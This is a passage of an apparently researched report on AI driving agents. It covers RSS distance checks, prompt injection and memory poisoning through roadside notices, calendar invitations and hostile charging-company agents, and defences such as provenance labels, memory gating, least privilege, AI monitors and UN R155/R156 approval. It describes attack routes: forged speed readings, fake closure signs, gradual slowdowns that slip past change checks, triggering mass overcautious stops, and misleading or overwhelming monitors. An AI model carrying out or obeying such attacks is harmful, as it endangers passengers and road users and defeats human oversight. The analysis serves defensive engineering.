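Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 metres during its response time, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and another 84.5 metres while braking. The front car travels about 39.1 metres before it stops, so the safe gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

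If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time and brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than b_f or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used formal logic to verify the rules for cars in the same lane.

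As a check on an agent, the rule would reject a proposal to follow 40 metres behind in this example, whether the agent had misread a sign or believed that its passenger was late. But the 58 metres depends on its inputs, as the same formula shows:

| Change to the example | Calculated safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², for example on a wet road | 86 m |
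| The front car might stop instantly | 97 m |
| A forged reading gives the front car's speed as 30 m/s | 41 m |

The forged reading is the most useful to an attacker. The check would calculate correctly from that reading but accept a gap of 41 metres when the car needs 58.

The most cautious assumption is that the front car might stop instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because it would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the limits, since the limits determine what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

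### What the check guarantees

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about dividing safety into conditions that software can check than about how to drive safely. Such a check guarantees that the vehicle won't cause the collisions its rules cover, whatever the agent proposes. This guarantee holds only if the sensor data is accurate, other road users stay within the assumed limits, the vehicle responds as its mathematical model predicts, and the check and any backup controller run correctly and on time.

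An attacker can try to break these conditions instead of defeating the rule, most obviously with false sensor data. Damage to the vehicle can have a similar effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail when a physical fault changes how a system moves.

Attackers can also target the safety check itself. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if a fault in the operating system crashes the safety controller or the decision module. *S3A* (2012) moves both to a separate chip and has the decision module monitor the main computer as well as the physical system. This is a strong argument for running a car's safety check on hardware that its AI agent can't reach.

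Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the listed collisions. It does not ensure that the journey serves the passenger or that a slowdown is justified.

### Were the slowed plans safe?

In both of Eslami and Yu's speed experiments, the safety check approved the reduced speeds, which they call physically safe. In the test with the false roadside notice, one target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h (25 to 10 m/s). These figures can be used directly in the RSS formula.

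If the slowed car is behind one still travelling at 25 m/s, its required gap is zero, because it would stop in a shorter distance than the car in front. By this rule, it is safe at any distance. But a car approaching it from behind at 25 m/s needs a gap of about 91 metres instead of 58. If that car's driver looks up only 58 metres away, she is closing at 15 m/s and has less than four seconds before a collision.

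RSS makes the driver approaching from behind responsible for the gap to the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if the front car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in front. Resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different proof.

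"Physically safe" therefore covers only the risk that the slowed car will hit something. Eslami and Yu's simulation shows that a check with only upper limits on speed is incomplete, but it didn't include other traffic, so it can't show how often a slowed car would lead to a crash.

### Lower limits and checks on change

Adding a lower limit, such as a minimum speed relative to the surrounding traffic, would have flagged the 36 km/h plan on a fast road, but it would also flag a car that slows for fog, a burst tyre or a child near the kerb. A lower limit also can't safely be enforced like an upper one, because forcing a car to accelerate could cause a collision, while forcing it to brake is usually tolerable. It should therefore only start a further check or move the car to a slower lane, and the distance rules should always override it.

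Eslami and Yu's safety check keeps no record of earlier target speeds, so it treats a target of 40 km/h the same whether the previous one was 45 or 80. A check that kept a short record could flag a sudden drop when the road, weather and traffic haven't changed. It would also raise false alarms, because a genuine warning about a crash beyond the next hill would cause the same kind of drop before the crash came into view. An attacker could avoid the check by lowering the speed gradually, or by planting the false memory before the trip so that the car is slow from the start.

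The car can use independent sensing to check the reason for the slowdown. If a roadside message gives a limit of 40 km/h, the car can look for a matching sign and measure how fast other cars are going. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent systems for detecting any object, and Eslami and Yu propose comparing information over time, between sensors and with maps. But a camera can miss a sign behind a lorry, and maps are often out of date at roadworks, where temporary limits are common. The speed of other cars isn't conclusive either, since drivers often ignore such limits.

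No one appears to have measured how often any of these checks raises a false alarm on an AI driving agent. Even a low rate would matter. If a check wrongly flagged one trip in 1,000, a fleet making 100,000 trips a week would have 100 false alarms each week. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance interventions as a property to consider in a runtime assurance system.

These comparisons also take time, which is one reason Eslami and Yu want to keep the fixed safety check as the final barrier. The slower checks could test whether the agent's reasons are trustworthy while the fixed check continues to prevent collisions.

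The car's response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. If the car stopped every time, the check would give attackers a new way to stop it. If the agent requests an unexplained slowdown, the car could instead ignore the request and let the conventional planner follow the posted limits.

### The safe stop as a target

A backup controller has to bring a vehicle to a state in which it can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a road vehicle stopping in a safe location and a fixed-wing aircraft flying in circles. But a motorway lane isn't a safe location, and an attacker may want a car to stop there.

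Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for ways to make self-driving software overcautious by placing ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, where a competent driver would keep going. Their testing program found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could cause an emergency stop, and one could prevent the car from reaching its destination in another way.

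In one case, Apollo added a safety margin around nearby objects and treated a lane as blocked if too little width remained. The margin prevents scrapes, but it also allows an object beside the lane to reduce the space the planner treats as available. In demonstrations using simulation and recorded sensor data, objects completely off the road permanently stopped cars on an empty road and at an empty junction.

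These planners are several years old and contained no language model, and Wan and colleagues didn't attack vehicles in service. But their argument applies more widely. Companies have a strong incentive to make a car stop when in doubt, because a fatal crash can ruin them. An attacker can exploit that caution to block the road outside a fire station or make a car brake sharply on a motorway exit. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a rival company might want to damage a robotaxi service's reputation.

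A mass stop can strand passengers in moving traffic. In Wuhan, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with cars passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction", without giving details. No public evidence indicates an attack or a connection to the flaws that Wan and colleagues found.

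A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic signals across about a third of the city. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But some cars requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late and cars blocked junctions. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports second-hand that almost 1,600 stops lasted at least two minutes and that one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

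An attacker could cause a similar jam without cutting the power. A false message that made hundreds of cars request help at once could overload the remote staff in the same way, even if every car behaved cautiously. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters after the power cut that operators need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would shorten the delays, but a car that can still steer and sense its surroundings could also leave the junction or reach the hard shoulder before it waits for an answer.

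## Limits on what the agent trusts, remembers and may do

A fixed safety check can stop a car from hitting things, but it will allow a slow drive to the wrong place. To prevent that, a carmaker has to stop the attack earlier, before the agent turns a false statement into a plan. The carmaker can restrict which text the agent trusts, what the agent saves and which tools it can use. It can also run a second program that watches for attacks that get past these limits.

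### Labels on incoming text

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that better filters for hostile wording can help against prompt injection only up to a point, because the same words can be an attack or an ordinary request. One of them examined all 45 attack tasks in two tests of AI agents, AgentDojo and WASP, and for each one found a plausible situation in which a legitimate user would want the same thing. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address looks like theft, but a traveller might request it for a visa application. These scenarios are one person's judgement, and they don't make filters useless, but they do show that wording alone isn't always enough to tell an attack from a legitimate request.

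Siu and colleagues would instead have the system answer four questions before every action:

- Did someone with the authority to give this command give it?
- Is the agent allowed to pursue the overall task?
- Does this action serve that task?
- May this information go where the action would send it?

The first question depends on provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from and what has handled it. In one example, an agent summarising a web page finds an instruction to delete something, supposedly on behalf of an administrator. Nothing on the page can prove that an administrator authorised the instruction, but a record that it came from a web page is enough reason for the agent to refuse it.

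Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, describe a security system for vehicles in which every input must carry a source and a trust label (authenticated, external, tool or memory). Because a model can ignore a label in its input, the program that runs the tools should also check the label. That program can then refuse to unlock a door when the request came from a web page, whatever the model outputs.

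Labels become less useful when a model mixes its inputs. If it summarizes an owner's request and a web page together, no program can reliably tell which words came from which source. Zha and Wang, who demonstrated the worm that spreads between agents, therefore treat everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too, and the model can't remove that label. This is safe, but a car's agent might read signs, roadside notices and partner messages all day, so almost everything it wrote would soon be untrusted.

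A carmaker can avoid some of this by keeping free text away from the model. Zha and Wang allow a trusted program to read a suspicious file if the program returns only something limited, such as an error code. Similarly, a program could extract the speed limit, stretch of road and expiry time from a roadside notice and discard the comments. Hostile instructions in the comments would never reach the model, although a false speed limit would. The car would also lose useful comments, such as a warning that the diversion passes under a low bridge.

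Road signs don't fit a rule that only authenticated sources may give commands, because a car has to respect a genuine sign without knowing who put it up. One solution is to treat a sign as evidence about the road instead of a command to the agent. The manufacturer's driving rules would then determine how the car responds. A sign that reads "proceed" would have no effect while people were on the crossing, because no driving rule allows a sign to override the presence of pedestrians.

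### Recognising signs that the car should obey

Chang and colleagues, who found that models often follow false signs or ignore real ones, built a defence meant to prevent both errors. It uses the same model three times:

1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image.
2. The second compares that list with the user's instruction and the safety rules for the setting, and classifies the text as helpful or misleading.
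3. The third writes the plan. If the text is helpful, the plan follows the text alone, without the user's instruction. If it is misleading, the plan follows the user's instruction and disregards the text.

One of their comparisons gives these rates without and with the defence:

| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
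| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

Most of the improvement is in following real signs. A simpler filter that removed every instruction from the image did much worse in tests on GPT-4o, because it blocked all the helpful text along with all the misleading text. The three-step defence let through at most 5.3% of the misleading text, across seven styles of wording, and preserved 81 to 100% of the helpful text.

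The listing step can do harm without the classification step. It raised the rate at which Gemini followed misleading text from 5.5% to 36%, and Claude's from 11.5% to 29%. In this comparison, only GPT-4o followed misleading text less often, despite the paper's claim that the listing step alone moderately suppresses misleading behaviour. Listing the text apparently makes a model more likely to act on it, whether or not the text is true.

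The defence was also weak against faint noise added to the whole image by an attacker with full access to the model. The attack still succeeded 34 to 56% of the time, compared with 85 to 94% without the defence. JPEG compression was more effective, reducing the rate to between 3 and 8%. It also erased helpful instructions that the researchers had encoded as noise, which they count as a drawback. This hardly matters for a car, because road authorities do not issue warnings as invisible noise.

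These rates come from image editing and household robot tasks. The vehicle evidence is three single examples: a misleading billboard, a "Road Closed" sign and a drone choosing a roof. The defence handled all three correctly. In the drone example, a sign labelled a roof as safe, but the defence rejected it because there were people on the roof. Chang and colleagues don't report how long the defence's three calls take, but acknowledge that the delay could be a problem for driving. If each call took 23 seconds, as GPT-5's did in Kirmayr and colleagues' tests, the defence would be too slow to use at a junction.

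A convincing fake closure sign would probably still work, because the classifying model receives only the image and the instruction. The third step makes this mistake worse by dropping the user's instruction.

Checking the sign against a map or a traffic service could expose the fake, but only if those sources are independent. Suppose an attacker sends a false closure notice to a traffic service, and the map provider copies it. The car then has two sources that agree, but both depend on the same false report. A provenance record would expose this only if it listed the original sender rather than just the map provider.

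### What may enter memory

Zha and Wang's defence divides an agent's memory into a candidate store and a trusted store. Summaries, notes and outside content go into the candidate store, which the software never loads into the model's context window automatically. A fixed program moves an entry to the trusted store only if the entry:

- fits a predefined format
- comes from a permitted source
- applies only where it is allowed to, for example to one user
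- claims no more authority than the rules allow
- expires within a set time

The model can propose a memory entry but can't approve it. The format test rejects commands, changes to permissions and free-form instructions for the future. Notes for a single task expire when the task ends, and the agent can't edit the files that define its identity and policies.

These rules could stop the false note that a car must stay below 45 km/h. The format might include a speed restriction for mechanical faults, but the only permitted source would be the car's own diagnostics, so a restriction from a calendar invitation would be rejected. An attacker who had corrupted the diagnostics would still be able to plant the note.

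Zha and Wang report that their full defence, including limits on the agent's actions, blocked every attack they had demonstrated while normal work continued. They tested it on only one of their three agent frameworks and give no success rates or delays. They also prove that hostile text can't be saved, read back and then used for a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read, labels all hostile content correctly and denies the high-risk action. But the design lets a person approve such an action, and the proof doesn't cover mistaken approvals.

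Torres and colleagues, who planted false memories through emails and calendar invitations, use language models to decide what to save. The middle setting of their defence, AM-Sentry, scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on its origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and future usefulness (u). It then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The software saves the candidate if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8, and the software rejects it.

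A fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is always zero, whoever sent it. If the scoring model classed the 45 km/h note as an essential fact, the note's usefulness would be 0.6 even with a reliability of zero, and the agent would save it. This may partly explain why the middle setting still admitted at least 70% of the false memories with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini.

The strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any memory that seems too likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model then checks whether the first was misled. This setting admitted 15% of the false memories on average with three of the four models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1. Torres and colleagues also added a screen that examines memories again when the agent retrieves them. With both defences, the complete attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three better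 models and 20% of the time with Llama.

In office tests by Torres and colleagues, the defence reduced answer quality only slightly. On the assistant they discuss in most detail, quality typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. The strict setting might also reduce quality more in a car, where nearly every useful memory, such as a dislike of motorways, is supposed to change what the agent does.

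*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how a memory affects the agent's behaviour instead of relying on the memory's wording. It returns an agent to the moment before a decision and runs it twice, once with its original memories and once with a single memory rewritten to remove anything suspicious. The original memory counts as harmful if the rewrite changes the agent's next action, prevents an attack or rule violation, or allows a failed task to succeed. Each comparison is run three times, and the majority result is used.

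This is too slow while an agent is working, so Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the results using information available before the agent acts. This detector scores every memory the agent retrieves, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the risky ones. Across three kinds of attack and three sets of tasks, the attack success rate fell from 20–77% to 3–6%. The largest drop, from 77.4% to 3.3%, was for planted memories that stay dormant until a sensitive subject comes up. In the same test, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 11.5% to 56%.

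DriftGuard adds about 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting. This delay is acceptable for choosing a route but not for braking, since a car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time.

The evidence for driving is weaker. Pan and colleagues tested detection on memories from Agent-Driver, the research driving system that Chen and colleagues had attacked, but they didn't measure whether the defence prevented wrong paths. When set to flag 10% of harmless memories, the detector caught 65 to 73% of harmful ones, depending on the agent's model. The agent retrieved four memories at a time, so if false alarms were independent, about a third of decisions based only on harmless memories would involve at least one false alarm.

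DriftGuard learned from changes to one memory at a time, so it may miss memories that are harmful only in combination. The model that rewrites a hostile memory also has to read it, so the attacker can try to mislead that model too.

### What a misled agent can still do

Some false text will get past these defences, so the agent's permissions matter. Zha and Wang tested their worm against ordinary permission settings. Blocking messaging stopped the worm from spreading but not from persisting in the agent's files, and blocking file writing did the reverse. Only a minimal setting that blocked both abilities stopped the worm from spreading and persisting, but it also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

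They therefore let permissions depend on what the agent has read. After reading untrusted text, the agent can still summarise or extract information, but it needs someone's approval to send messages, change settings or write to trusted memory. This restriction lasts until the software clears the agent's context or validates the content by fixed rules. A car's agent that reads outside text all day would rarely have its full permissions.

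Separating roles reduces this problem. The agent that reads messages from a charging company could have no tools and return only a time, a place and a price. Another agent, which never reads those messages, could control the door locks. Eslami and Yu apply the same principle by separating the Personal Agent from the Driving Strategy Agent. In Petrovic and colleagues' design, an agent that delegates a task passes on its objective but not its list of trusted sources, so the second agent doesn't automatically trust the same sources.

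Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. In a car, this includes restricting how an agent can use each tool. For example, an assistant might be allowed to set a route only to places that the passenger named or picked from a list, and to message only existing contacts. The limit on messages would inconvenience a passenger who wanted to text a new colleague, but it would block an injected request to send the car's position to a stranger.

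Permissions should also expire. A courier's access to the boot could last ten minutes and work only at the delivery address. Expiry limits the harm if someone steals access unnoticed, though it gives no protection during those ten minutes. It can also inconvenience the owner, for instance if her own permission needs renewing in an underground car park with no signal.

The strongest restriction is to give the cabin assistant no path to the driving functions. If no connection from its computer can carry a steering command, no wording can make it steer. In Eslami and Yu's design, however, the passenger's wishes are supposed to influence the driving, so some path has to remain. It could be a form with a few fixed fields, such as arrival time and a choice between normal and gentle driving. With no field for speed restrictions, the form would block the 45 km/h note, but it would also block a passenger's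 genuine request to stay below 45 km/h to protect a wedding cake. Memory shared between the two agents could also let information bypass the form.

### One hostile message

Suppose a car's assistant requests a slot from a charging company's agent, which an attacker controls. The agent confirms a time and place, but also asks the assistant to send the owner's phone number and live location to an outside address. It claims that this car model must stay below 60 km/h until a battery inspection, and asks the assistant to remember the company as the owner's preferred charger.

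| Control | Request for personal data | False speed restriction | False preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the sender's signature | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Passing on only the time, place and price | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Fewer permissions after reading outside text | Stops it unless the driver approves | No effect on this trip | Stops it unless the driver approves |
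| Rules for entering trusted memory | No effect | Stops it on later trips | Stops it |
| A fixed form for driving goals | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Fixed safety check | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The signature is valid because the message comes from the company's agent. Passing on only the booking details is the most effective single control, but it works only if the carmaker predicted which details a booking needs. If the company sometimes has to explain that the entrance is on another street, a developer may add a comment field, which the attacker can use.

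With a comments field, the other controls become important. The assistant can't send the owner's details without her approval, and the false preference doesn't enter trusted memory. The assistant might still accept the speed claim for this trip, but it has no field for passing the claim to the Driving Strategy Agent. It could still repeat the claim aloud, and if the owner is driving, she may slow down herself.

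None of these controls detects a false charging slot, because a charging company has the authority to send the time and place. The car could arrive with a low battery when no charger is free. A second booking service or a live record of the charger's use might show that the slot is false, if the attacker didn't control those as well.

### AI monitors and CyberLLM

A second AI could check the first one's inputs and proposed actions. In the charging example, it might flag the request for a live location as unnecessary for a booking, even if nobody had written a rule about it. CyberLLM applies this idea to a vehicle's defences, using language models both to look for weaknesses or intrusions and to check the planned response:

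1. Fixed rules scan the software, the activity logs and the connections between components. One rule flags more than ten failed logins in a minute, for example. Language models then review the findings and look for others.
2. Another model decides whether the response should be absent, soft, moderate or hard. Records of past incidents, or a failed first response, can only make it stronger.
3. A fixed playbook chooses the main steps. A model may add some, mainly to gather evidence or confirm that a repair worked.
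4. A guard program checks each step against the same four questions that Siu and colleagues propose.
5. A separate model judges whether the step serves its stated objective. It can veto a step but can't approve one that the guard has refused.

Petrovic and colleagues tested only the part of their system that scans source code. They wrote nine software modules resembling those in a car, such as an update agent and a key store, and planted 47 flaws in them. They also wrote two modules without flaws. Fixed rules alone found 16 of the 47 flaws, or 34%. With GPT-4o added, the system found about 33, or 70%, and still raised no false alarms on the two clean modules.

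The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because two files are a very small sample and the researchers didn't count unexpected findings in the nine flawed modules as errors. A finding also counted as correct if it was within three lines of a planted flaw, even if it named the wrong kind. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might find more flaws.

More importantly, the test covered scanning code for flaws, which is different from responding to an intrusion. It didn't measure the log scanner, the choice of response, the guard or the model with the veto, and it involved no attack on a running vehicle. The paper's claim that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval describes what the system was designed to do, not a test result.

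A monitor can also be attacked, because a language model that reads hostile text to judge it can be misled by that text. Petrovic and colleagues expect the model with the veto to be unaffected if an attacker misleads the scanners, but its input includes the context of the action, which could contain the attacker's words. If the model in the decision step returns a malformed answer, the system chooses no response, so an attacker who could garble the answer might prevent a response.

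Eslami and Yu answer this objection by giving the monitor narrow authority and never letting it override the fixed safety check. A compromised monitor could miss an attack or raise false alarms, but it couldn't approve a manoeuvre that the fixed check had rejected. CyberLLM's veto follows a similar principle.

That limits the harm but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can also benefit from refusals. If a monitor could block any action, an attacker could make it block a software repair or a request for help. CyberLLM's responses can also escalate after a refusal, so repeated false alarms might push a car towards a harsher response than the original problem called for. If a defence learns from attacks, an attacker can get it to block legitimate work by making ordinary requests resemble the attacks it has learned.

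A narrow monitor could instead hold a suspicious message, keep it out of memory and alert the security team, while the car kept driving under the fixed check. This would contain a real intrusion more slowly. For a compromised driving computer, that delay could matter more than a false alarm, so the right limits on a monitor depend on which component it monitors.

### Lowering the agency level

Eslami and Yu suggest that a vehicle could also reduce its agent's abilities when there are signs of an attack. An agent that normally coordinates several tasks might lose access to its memory and outside tools, and be limited to making recommendations. A planted memory would then have no effect, and a hostile partner service couldn't reach the agent.

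They also note that an attacker may want the car to disable its agent. An obviously hostile message could trigger the alarm and make the car do so. The attacker could then send a forged road closure, which the agent would have checked against other sources but a simpler navigation program would accept. If the target is a fleet, one obviously hostile message might disable the agents in hundreds of cars.

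A more selective response would remove only the suspect ability. If a charging company's messages look hostile, the car can stop reading them and still check road closures against other sources. If a memory looks false, the car can ignore it and anything derived from it, provided it has kept a record of where each memory came from. The ability should be restored according to fixed rules, since a compromised agent could argue for getting it back. A single alarm shouldn't be able to restrict a whole fleet indefinitely.

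Restricting the agent must also not leave the car without a driver. A self-driving car should be able to finish its trip using only its conventional planner, because the passenger may be asleep or unable to drive. When a person is driving, losing the assistant is mostly an inconvenience, although a loud warning about it at a busy junction could distract them.

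## Standards, approval and the state of the evidence

A carmaker chooses its own mix of these defences, but in Europe, Japan and many other places it can't sell a new type of car until an approval authority accepts that the car is adequately protected. The authority relies heavily on the maker's analysis of the risks, which is usually based on ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The standard is voluntary, but *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, describes it as widely used to meet the binding UN rules.

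### The risk analysis, step by step

The standard's method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A maker might apply it to an assistant that reads incoming messages to the driver and can change the route.

1. Assets: The engineers list what needs protecting and in what respect. Here, nobody but the driver should be able to change the route, and her messages should stay private.
2. Damage: They describe what could go wrong and rate it from negligible to severe for safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. A needless detour might be moderate for operation. A night-time trip to a place where a robber is waiting would rate much higher for safety, though the asset is the same.
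3. Threat: They state what would cause the damage, such as a stranger changing the route through a message.
4. Attack path: The attacker texts the driver that her meeting has moved and adds an instruction to update the destination. She asks the assistant to read the text, the model treats the instruction as hers, and it calls the route tool.
5. Feasibility: They rate how easily an attacker could follow that path, from very low to high.
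6. Risk: They combine the damage and feasibility ratings into a value from 1 to 5.
7. Treatment: The maker avoids the risk by removing the feature, reduces it, shares it through insurance or a contract, or accepts it and records why.

The maker could reduce this risk by letting the assistant set a route only to a place the driver has named aloud. The route tool would then reject the injected instruction. The message could still convince the driver that the meeting has moved, but the maker would probably accept that risk because a text could fool her in any car.

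The feasibility rating is the hardest to apply to an agent. An annex to the standard offers an optional scoring method, which adds points for what the attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack. These illustrative scores are for the text-message attack under two assumptions about the model:

| What the attacker needs | A public model that anyone can test | A private model |
|---|---|---|
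| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 14 |
| Feasibility | High (0–13) | Medium (14–19) |

The attack's rating drops to medium only because the attacker can't practise on the same model. If someone later published wording that worked, an attacker would need almost no time or skill.

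### UN Regulations 155 and 156

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) makes risk analysis a legal duty for vehicle manufacturers. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes by which it finds, treats and monitors risks. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years.

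Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes the vehicle's parts, the connections between them and any outside systems they use. It must also manage the risks its suppliers introduce, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test that protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated as high.

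National authorities assess the management system and the vehicle separately. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has one model report for auditing the management system and another for assessing and testing the vehicle. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says it also interviews people involved. It describes this audit-based approach as very different from that of conventional vehicle regulations.

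After approval, the maker must watch for attacks on cars already on the road, keep data that would let investigators analyse an attack, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity.

Regulation 156 covers software updates, over the air and in the workshop. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The software company itemis explains that the RXSWIN identifies the software configuration relevant to a system's approval. The maker must be able to show which software versions belong to each RXSWIN and assess whether each update affects the approval. If an update fails, the maker must be able to restore the previous state, according to the certification company UL. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) lists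 a proposal to revise the certificates because a newer series of amendments may require makers to change their update management systems.

In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new types whose makers use software updates to change approved characteristics after sale, and since July 2024 to all other new types. In Great Britain, Regulation 155 has applied to new types since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne.

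Both regulations belong to a 1958 agreement that the United States, Canada and China have not joined, so they don't bind makers there unless national law adopts similar rules. They also cover only road vehicles and certain agricultural vehicles, so drones, trains, ships and city traffic control agents need no approval under either.

### Whether the rules assume predictable parts

Eslami and Yu argue that ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN rules assume deterministic components with predictable behaviour, and so can't deal with failures of an agent's memory, goals or reasoning. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* makes the narrower claim that TARA was developed for deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces, and presents AgentHeLLM as an attempt to adapt it.

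Nothing in Regulation 155 limits its requirements to deterministic components, so the broader claim is too strong as a description of a maker's duties. The maker has to consider a long list of threats and "any other relevant risk". The list includes accepting information from an untrusted source, which describes a hostile text message fairly well. It also includes tricking an innocent person into enabling an attack and using third-party applications to attack the vehicle. If the listed countermeasures aren't sufficient, the maker must find others. An authority could therefore refuse to approve a car whose maker had added an assistant and ignored prompt injection.

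The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". If a charging company's agent deliberately misreports whether a slot is free, every component in the car still works as designed. A manufacturer might therefore claim that this is a commercial dispute, not a cyber threat. The entry on untrusted sources suggests otherwise, but an authority would have to decide.

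The criticism is more convincing about how engineers would carry out these duties, starting with the feasibility rating. The scoring method counts what an attacker needs but not how often the attack works, so a message that succeeds once in 100 attempts scores the same as one that succeeds 90 times. Forged sensor signals also work only some of the time, so the problem isn't unique to language models. Because the scoring method is optional, a maker could add a measured success rate. But that rate would depend on the wording and design tested, as it did with Burbano and colleagues' signs, so a low rate may only mean that the tester chose a poor attack.

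Testing is another difficulty, because a language model may not behave the same way twice. The authority tests a vehicle by sampling, to confirm that the maker has built the protection it described. If a gateway with a fixed rule blocks a forged brake message in such a test, it should block the same message the next day. In Kirmayr and colleagues' tests, however, GPT-5.2 handled some ambiguous requests correctly on one attempt and failed on another.

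More trials help, but only up to a point. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%, so someone who sent the message to 10,000 cars might redirect about 100 of them. The calculation also applies only to this wording of the message, and a real attacker would keep changing it.

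The rules on change control may fit agents worst. The identifier under Regulation 156 tracks software versions, but an agent can start behaving differently without any change to the car's software, for example when a supplier replaces the model on its server, the agent saves a new memory, or a partner service changes what it sends. Regulation 155's duty to report changes could cover a replaced model. It can't sensibly cover memories, because the authority would receive a notice each time a car recorded a minor preference, such as a driver's dislike of motorways. The authority could instead approve the rules for what may enter memory, such as those Zha and Wang propose, and require the maker to report changes to those rules.

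Fixed safety checks and programs that restrict the agent's tools avoid all of these difficulties because they behave the same way each time and have version numbers. A manufacturer that relies on them for protection will find approval easier than one that relies on the model to resist attacks.

### Automated driving rules and other guidance

As of early October 2026, new UN rules for automated driving are close to taking effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story, reports that in June a UN forum adopted identical sets of rules under two agreements. One set becomes a regulation under the 1958 agreement, so countries applying it recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China supported. It doesn't provide for mutual recognition, and each country has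 to put it into national law.

UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the 1958 version, provisionally numbered 185, can't take effect until late January 2027. In the official notice, dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global version, which requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. The maker also has to write a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument, used in place of a single performance figure, that the vehicle is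 safe enough to sell.

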